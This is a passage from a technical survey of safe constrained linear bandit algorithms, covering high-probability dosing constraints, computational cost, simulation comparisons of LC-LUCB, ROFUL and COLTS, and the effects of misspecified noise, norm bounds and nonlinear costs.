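$$g(a_t)\Big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle + R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big) \ \le\ \tau .$$

An example with two patients shows how this differs from a limit on the mean. Their mean costs at full dose are 0.5 and 0.1, the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2, and the parameters are $\tau = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

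| | Mean cost 0.5 | Mean cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest $g$ with the mean within the limit | 0.80 | 1 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit at that dose | 50% | 6.7% |
| Largest $g$ under the new condition | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit at that dose | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The second patient's full dose has a mean cost far below the limit, but one such patient in fifteen would still exceed it. The new condition is stricter than normal noise requires, because it must hold for every noise distribution with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A doctor who knew the noise was exactly normal could use a factor of 0.41 for the first patient and still keep the chance of exceeding the limit at 1 per cent.

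The guarantee applies to each round separately. To keep a whole run of 10,000 rounds within the limit with probability 99 per cent, one could divide $\delta$ by 10,000, which lowers the first patient's factor from 0.36 to 0.26. The confidence ellipsoids may also fail to contain the true vectors, which has a separate probability.

### The dosing algorithm

The algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, divides each measured reward and cost by $g(a_t)$. This gives linear measurements at $X_t$ with noise of the usual size, so the learner can estimate both vectors by ridge regression. It then computes an optimistic reward and a pessimistic cost for the next patient. If the optimistic reward is positive, the best choice is the largest dose that meets the condition with the pessimistic cost. Otherwise, the best choice is no dose, which gives no information.

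Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, even if an adversary chooses the patients. The effect of caution is easy to bound. Let $m$ be the patient's mean cost at full dose, $w$ its confidence width, and $k = R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. The pessimistic cost is at most $m + 2w$, so the learner's factor falls short of the best permitted one by at most

$$\frac{2w}{m+2w+k} .$$

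This is proportional to the width at $X_t$ when $w$ is small, and any positive dose narrows that width. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the total without requiring an enlarged bonus or forced exploration.

In the earlier models, short actions gave little information, which was one reason a small margin made the problem harder. Here a tiny dose is as informative as a full one, because the noise shrinks along with the signal. This strong assumption would fail for a laboratory test with a fixed measurement error, since dividing by a small $g(a_t)$ would magnify that error. The action is also one-dimensional, because the patient fixes the direction and the learner chooses only how far to go.

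The $d\sqrt T$ bound doesn't include the reward lost by imposing the stricter requirement, because regret compares the learner with the best dose that meets the same requirement. For the first patient in the table, that dose gives less than half the reward of the best dose under a limit on the mean. The stricter requirement may still be worthwhile when a single overdose or collision does lasting harm.

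### Rewards and costs that are not linear

Extending the analysis to more general functions mainly requires replacing the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often a learner can be very uncertain about the action it plays. The usual substitute is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Suppose two functions from the permitted class almost agree on all the actions played so far but differ by more than $\epsilon$ on the next one, so the earlier measurements don't determine its value. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which this happens at every step. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. Pacchiano and colleagues use it to bound the regret of OPNLB, a nonlinear version of OPLB that keeps the limit on the average cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano use it to extend their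 dosing algorithm to general reward and cost functions.

Ridge regression also needs a replacement. Sridharan and Yoo, who still require every action to be safe, use an online regression oracle, which is any procedure that predicts each new measurement from the earlier ones with a small total squared error. The learner builds error bars around the oracle's predictions and uses them to convert the action proposed by a standard online learning algorithm into one it can certify as safe. Their regret bound combines the errors of the oracle and the online learning algorithm, the eluder dimension of the constraint class, and a measure of how hard it is to explore safely in that class. For linear constraints, the conversion is a scaling step and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$. For other classes, safe exploration can be so hard that no safe algorithm learns, as in their examples where the learner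 can never leave its initial safe set.

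## Which algorithms can be computed, and how do they compare in simulations?

Every UCB-style algorithm for this problem maximises an optimistic reward, which is convex because it is a linear function of the action plus a norm. Maximising a convex function over a convex set can be very hard. Unlike in minimisation, where every local minimum is also the global one, every corner of the set may be a local maximum, and a cube in 50 dimensions has about $10^{15}$ corners.

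Finding the action with the highest optimistic reward is NP-hard in general. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that ordinary linear bandits, which have no safety constraint, already have this difficulty. The difficulty also depends on the shape of the action set. On a unit ball with no safety constraint, the highest optimistic reward is the length of the longest vector in the confidence ellipsoid, and an eigenvalue decomposition and a one-dimensional search are enough to find that vector.

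ROFUL and DOSS also have to search the optimistic set, which may not be convex.

### Checking the ends of rays

If the action set consists of finitely many segments from $x_0$, the learner can search it exactly. A convex function on a segment is highest at one of the two ends, so Pacchiano and colleagues only compare $x_0$ with the farthest certified point on each segment. When $x_0$ is the origin, there is a formula for that point. Along a unit vector $u$, on a segment of length $\ell$, the certified length is

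$$\min\left(\ell,\ \frac{\tau}{\langle u,\hat\mu_t\rangle + \beta_t\|u\|_{V_t^{-1}}}\right)$$

if the denominator is positive, and $\ell$ otherwise. Hutchinson and colleagues use the same formula for ROFUL, with a minus sign before the confidence width to find the ends of the optimistic set. With 1,000 segments in ten dimensions, the widths take about 100,000 multiplications per round, which is trivial for a computer.

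The method suits a trial with a fixed list of drugs at adjustable doses. It scales badly if the rays only approximate a ball or a cube. In ten dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 random rays is typically about 33 degrees from a given direction. If that direction is the reward vector's, an action along the nearest ray yields only about 83 per cent of the reward of an equally long action along the vector itself.

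Limiting only the average cost is a weaker requirement, but it makes this search harder. A probability distribution can mix several rays, so the best distribution need not lie at the end of any one ray. Pacchiano and colleagues note that OPLB may be intractable even on finitely many rays. This difficulty disappears with separate arms, where OPB solves one linear program per round.

### Replacing the ellipsoid by a shape with few corners

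For general convex sets, LC-LUCB has an approximate version that takes polynomial time. It encloses the confidence ellipsoid in a larger shape with only $2d$ corners, defined by the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The L1 norm of a vector is at most $\sqrt d$ times its ordinary length, so the larger shape contains the ellipsoid if its corners are

$$\hat\theta_t \pm \sqrt d\,\alpha_r\beta_t\,V_t^{-1/2}e_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d .$$

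The highest reward this shape allows for an action is the largest of $2d$ linear functions. The learner maximises each function over the pessimistic set, which is a convex problem, and plays the best of the $2d$ solutions. The new bonus is never smaller than the old one, so the optimism argument still holds. But the new bonus can be $\sqrt d$ times as large, which raises the regret bound from order $d\sqrt T$ to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for Thompson sampling.

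In the disc, after a thousand plays of $(0.4, 0)$, the four corners are about $(1.98, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(0.99, 12.6)$ and $(0.99, -12.6)$. The last two give the highest values, and their best certified actions are $(-0.744, \pm 0.668)$. Exact LC-LUCB chose the same two actions.

The optimistic set takes more computation. To pass the relaxed optimistic test for one constraint, an action only has to meet the limit for one of $2d$ possible cost vectors. With $m$ constraints, the learner has to try every combination of one cost vector per constraint and one of the $2d$ reward vectors, which means solving $(2d)^{m+1}$ programs. In nine dimensions, that is 324 programs for one constraint, which is still practical, but about 3.6 trillion for nine constraints. The relaxation therefore makes ROFUL usable with a single constraint and moderate $d$, although Gangrade and Saligrama call the algorithm computationally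 infeasible.

### One program per round

Thompson sampling has no norm in its objective, so each round takes a single program. Safe-LTS maximises a linear function over the pessimistic set. Each constraint then has the form

$$\langle x,\hat\mu_t^{(i)}\rangle + \beta_t\|V_t^{-1/2}x\| \ \le\ \tau_i ,$$

which is called a second-order cone constraint. Standard software handles such constraints well, provided that the action set is convex and has a manageable description. In their review of earlier work, Pacchiano and colleagues say that Safe-LTS can be intractable even on convex sets, but their own comparison table lists it as tractable, as do Moradipari and colleagues.

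For S-COLTS, the whole problem is a linear program if the action set is a polytope, and the final scaling step is a search over one number.

Cone constraints also become harder to handle as data accumulate. A learner with low regret plays mostly near one direction, so $V_t$ grows much faster in that direction than in others. Gangrade and Saligrama estimate that the ratio between the longest and shortest axes in the constraint grows at least like $t^{1/4}$, which is about 15 after 50,000 rounds. None of these programs has to be solved exactly, because errors of $1/t$ in each round $t$ add up to only about $\log T$. Reaching that accuracy multiplies the computation by a factor of order $\log t$.

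The last column of the table gives the number of programs in round 10,000 for nine dimensions, nine constraints and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Algorithm | Work in round $t$ | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB or ROFUL on finitely many rays | compare the ends of the rays | none |
| LC-LUCB, exact, convex set | NP-hard in general | |
| LC-LUCB with the L1 shape | $2d$ cone programs | 18 |
| Safe-LTS | 1 cone program | 1 |
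| S-COLTS, E-COLTS | at most 1 linear program | 1 |
| R-COLTS | $1+\lceil 4\log(t(t+1)/\delta)\rceil$ linear programs | 94 |
| ROFUL or DOSS, exact, convex set | NP-hard in general | |
| ROFUL or DOSS with the L1 shape | $(2d)^{m+1}$ linear programs | 3.6 trillion |

With four dimensions and one constraint, the relaxed DOSS solves 64 programs per round, fewer than the 94 that R-COLTS solves in round 10,000. Gangrade and Saligrama write that R-COLTS already takes clearly less computation in this case, but their comparison leaves out the constants. With two constraints, the relaxed DOSS solves 512 programs per round, and R-COLTS does take less computation.

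### Running times

Gangrade and Saligrama timed S-COLTS and Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints, alternating between the two algorithms each round to keep the comparison fair. On an ordinary laptop, 100 runs of 50,000 rounds took 18.7 minutes with S-COLTS (about 0.22 milliseconds per round) and 96.7 minutes with Safe-LTS (about 1.16 milliseconds per round), so S-COLTS was about 5.2 times as fast.

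The relaxed DOSS would take about 25 years to run one round of this problem at 0.22 milliseconds per program, while the relaxed LC-LUCB would take about 21 milliseconds to solve its 18 cone programs.

The ratio of 5.2 probably overstates the cost of cone constraints. The two algorithms ran on different MATLAB solvers, so part of the difference may come from the software. The program for Safe-LTS also imposed nine separate cone constraints, although all nine contain the same norm. With one extra variable $s$, the learner can write them as

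$$\beta_t\|V_t^{-1/2}x\| \le s, \qquad \langle x,\hat\mu_t^{(i)}\rangle + s \le \tau_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

which is one cone constraint and nine linear ones. Gangrade and Saligrama mention a related way of merging the constraints but didn't test it. They expect the advantage of S-COLTS to grow with the number of constraints, and this is less likely if the number of cones stays at one.

Differences in computing time matter when a learner must choose separately for millions of users, or many times per second in a control system, but a millisecond per decision is irrelevant to a company that changes its notifications once a day.

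### Which algorithm had the lowest regret?

| Comparison | Problem | Runs | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB and Safe-LTS | 10 segments in 10 dimensions | 10 per threshold | LC-LUCB |
| LC-LUCB and Safe-LTS | unit ball in 5 and 10 dimensions | 10 each | LC-LUCB |
| ROFUL and a fixed enlarged bonus | 10 segments in 2 dimensions, thresholds 0.25 to 1 | 30 | ROFUL |
| ROFUL and a fixed enlarged bonus | the same, thresholds 0.05 to 0.25 | 30 | about equal |
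| ROFUL and Safe-PE | 10 segments in 10 dimensions | 3 | ROFUL |
| S-COLTS and Safe-LTS | box in 9 dimensions, 9 constraints | 100 | S-COLTS, slightly |

In every row, the people who ran the test had designed at least one of the algorithms, and no outside method won. None of these experiments compares all three of LC-LUCB, ROFUL and S-COLTS on the same problem, so they don't give an overall ranking.

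All of the problems are synthetic. The nine constraints in the last row come from the adjacency matrix of a directed graph in a public matrix collection, but the matrix serves only as a convenient set of numbers, and the rewards and noise are artificial.

### LC-LUCB against Safe-LTS

In Pacchiano and colleagues' first experiment, the actions lie on ten segments from the origin. The segments end at the vector $v = (0, 1, \dots, 9)$, scaled to length 1, and its nine cyclic shifts. The reward vector is the scaled $v$, and the cost vector has the same entries in reverse order. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at each threshold, and the problem was hardest at 0.2.

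The design makes the choice of direction easy. Reward and cost add up to 1.42 at each of the ten end points, so the direction with the highest reward also has the lowest cost. The best end point has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.42, which makes it unsafe at only one of the three thresholds, $\tau = 0.2$. Even at that threshold, the best direction earns 0.475 at its longest safe length, while the next best earns 0.29. Choosing a direction is harder in the running example in the disc, where the most rewarding direction is too costly.

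The second experiment uses the unit ball, with reward and cost vectors drawn at random from the unit sphere and a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. LC-LUCB again had lower regret. But two random directions in ten dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the most rewarding action tends to have a low cost. That action exceeds the threshold in only about 13 per cent of such problems, or 19 per cent in five dimensions. Ten random problems in ten dimensions would probably include one or two where it does. The average therefore mostly reflects problems where the most rewarding action is safe.

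Pacchiano and colleagues replaced the ball with random rays to make LC-LUCB computable. They give the number of rays as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another. With 100 rays in ten dimensions, the nearest ray to a given direction is typically about 45 degrees away. If they measured regret against the best of these rays, the result is weak evidence of how LC-LUCB would perform on the ball itself.

### ROFUL against a fixed bonus and Safe-PE

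Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with GenOP, a general version of LC-LUCB that multiplies the reward bonus by a fixed number. In each trial they randomly drew the threshold, the reward and cost vectors, and ten directions in the plane. The measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

ROFUL had lower average regret than GenOP when thresholds were between 0.25 and 1. With thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but GenOP's regret varied less from trial to trial. A user who wants to avoid a very bad run might therefore prefer GenOP, which uses a fixed bonus, when the threshold is small.

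The settings somewhat favoured ROFUL. The reward vector had an average length of about 0.77, but the learner had only an upper bound of 1.41. GenOP must set its bonus from this bound, so its multiplier was between 3.8 and 12.3 in the first set of trials and between 12.3 and 58 in the second. Testing with a loose bound is still reasonable, because such bounds are common in practice.

The comparison with Safe-PE has the smallest sample, with only three trials. The ten segments run along the coordinate axes, and only the first axis has any reward or cost. ROFUL had clearly lower regret, even though the Safe-PE bound grows more slowly with the dimension. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that elimination methods often do worse than UCB in practice despite better bounds. Three trials of one simple problem add little evidence for this, but the large constants in the Safe-PE theorem also support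 it.

The PD-ROFUL simulation uses an easier problem because, on the original one, the algorithm's second phase would not have started within the run, and PD-ROFUL would have behaved exactly like ROFUL throughout. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowering the norm bound from 2 to 1.5 shortens the guaranteed length of the first phase by a factor of more than 18.

### The COLTS experiments

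In the problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints, every coordinate of an action lies between 0 and 1/3, all coordinates have equal weight in the reward, and every cost must stay below 0.27. Gangrade and Saligrama chose their noise radius of 0.5 after a pilot study of 41 noise levels on the same problem, with 100 runs of 1,000 rounds at each level, so the radius may suit this problem better than others.

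The simulations used the same noise for Safe-LTS and S-COLTS. This noise is little more than a hundredth of what the regret theorem requires for Safe-LTS, and about a tenth for S-COLTS. The test therefore shows how well the two algorithms work with tuned noise, and S-COLTS performed slightly better.

Neither algorithm broke a limit in any of its 100 runs, although $\delta = 0.1$ would have allowed violations in about ten. This is consistent with the error bars being wider than necessary, as expected, since they must hold for every permitted noise distribution. Even with no violations in 100 runs, the true failure rate on this problem could be as high as 3 per cent.

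The known safe action was the origin, so S-COLTS needed no warm-up, which could otherwise have used up the whole run.

For soft enforcement, Gangrade and Saligrama ran E-COLTS without its forced exploration. Over 50,000 rounds, its median regret was about 600 and its risk was about 3,300, an average excess of 0.066 per round, or roughly a quarter of the limit. The learner achieved this low regret partly by exceeding the limits. One extra noise draw per round lowered regret considerably and raised risk a little, and a second extra draw had a smaller effect.

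They also replaced the coupled noise with independent noise for the reward and each constraint. Regret roughly tripled, and risk fell by about a third. They suggest that independent noise behaves like coupled noise on a smaller scale. This makes it hard to tell from one noise level which design is better. A fairer test would adjust the two noise levels until the risks were equal and then compare the regrets.

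### What the user must supply

The guarantees also depend on numbers that the learner can't fully check. All the algorithms need the noise scale $R$, bounds on the lengths of the unknown vectors and the actions, the failure probability $\delta$, and, under hard enforcement, a safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama assume that the noise scale and all lengths are at most 1, so a user of their algorithm needs the same information to rescale the data.

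Errors in the cost values can make the learner violate the safety constraint, whereas errors in the reward values can only increase regret.

The noise scale $R$ affects the error bars in every round. Suppose that $R$ is 1 in the disc, but the user enters 0.1. After a thousand plays of length 0.4 along the best safe direction, the multiplier $\beta_t$ is 1.48 when it should be 5.80. If the noise is normal, the learner then has a 7 per cent chance in that round alone of underestimating the cost along this direction by more than its error bar, although the user asked for a 1 per cent chance over the whole run. Setting $R$ too high is safe, but it widens the error bars and raises the regret.

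A norm bound $S$ that is too low is most harmful at the start. If the cost vector in the disc has length 1 and the user sets $S$ to 0.5, the bound implies that every action of length up to 0.8 is safe. The worst of these actions has a cost of 0.8, twice the limit. Measurements soon correct the error in the directions that the learner tries, but not in the others.

Amani and colleagues' Safe-LUCB is especially vulnerable to the same mistake because it relies on the norm bound alone throughout its exploration phase. In the rotated disc, the learner would explore on a circle of radius 0.8, and a third of its exploratory actions would be unsafe. This would continue for the whole phase, because the learner doesn't use its estimates to choose actions until the phase ends.

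LC-LUCB has a similar weakness if the user misstates the cost of $x_0$. Suppose the known safe action is $(0.4, 0)$, with true cost 0.32, but the user enters 0.25. The algorithm then calculates that each unit of the first coordinate costs 0.625 instead of 0.8, and it certifies $(0.64, 0)$ as safe, although the true cost of that action is 0.51. More data cannot correct this error, because the algorithm never estimates the cost vector in the direction of $x_0$. The version with a warm-up does, so it is the better choice unless the cost of $x_0$ is known very precisely.

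If $x_0$ is unsafe, a learner with a warm-up keeps playing it and breaks the limit in every round. But the learner's upper confidence bound on the margin will eventually fall below zero, so a user who monitors that bound can stop the run.

Setting the failure probability $\delta$ cautiously has less effect than setting any other input cautiously, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. In the disc over 10,000 rounds, lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the error bars by about 5 per cent.

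### When the cost is not exactly linear

The largest assumption is linearity. If it fails, a safe learner can violate the constraint, because it starts with short actions and uses them to predict the cost of longer ones. After 1,000 plays of length 0.4 along the best safe direction, the learner in the disc could certify a length of 0.78. Suppose the cost rises by 0.4 per unit of length up to length 0.5, as before, but by 1 per unit after that. The short actions have the same costs as before, so the learner still certifies 0.78, where the true cost is $0.2 + 0.28 = 0.48$, above the limit of 0.4.

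If the user knows that the mean cost never differs from a linear function by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner can widen its error bars to stay safe. The differences in earlier rounds shift the estimated cost of an action $x$ by at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s<t}\big|x^\top V_t^{-1}x_s\big| \ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{t-1}\;\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} ,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is therefore enough to add $\varepsilon\sqrt{t-1}$ to $\beta_t$ in the cost test and to lower the threshold by $\varepsilon$. The known safe action must still pass the stricter test, or the learner must treat it separately.

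Even a small $\varepsilon$ leads to a large correction over a long run. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the correction is about 1 after 10,000 rounds, when $\beta_t$ in the disc is 1.53. After a million rounds it is 10, about six times $\beta_t$. Summing the correction over rounds with the elliptical potential lemma adds a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ to the regret bound, up to logarithms, so the bound no longer grows like $\sqrt T$.
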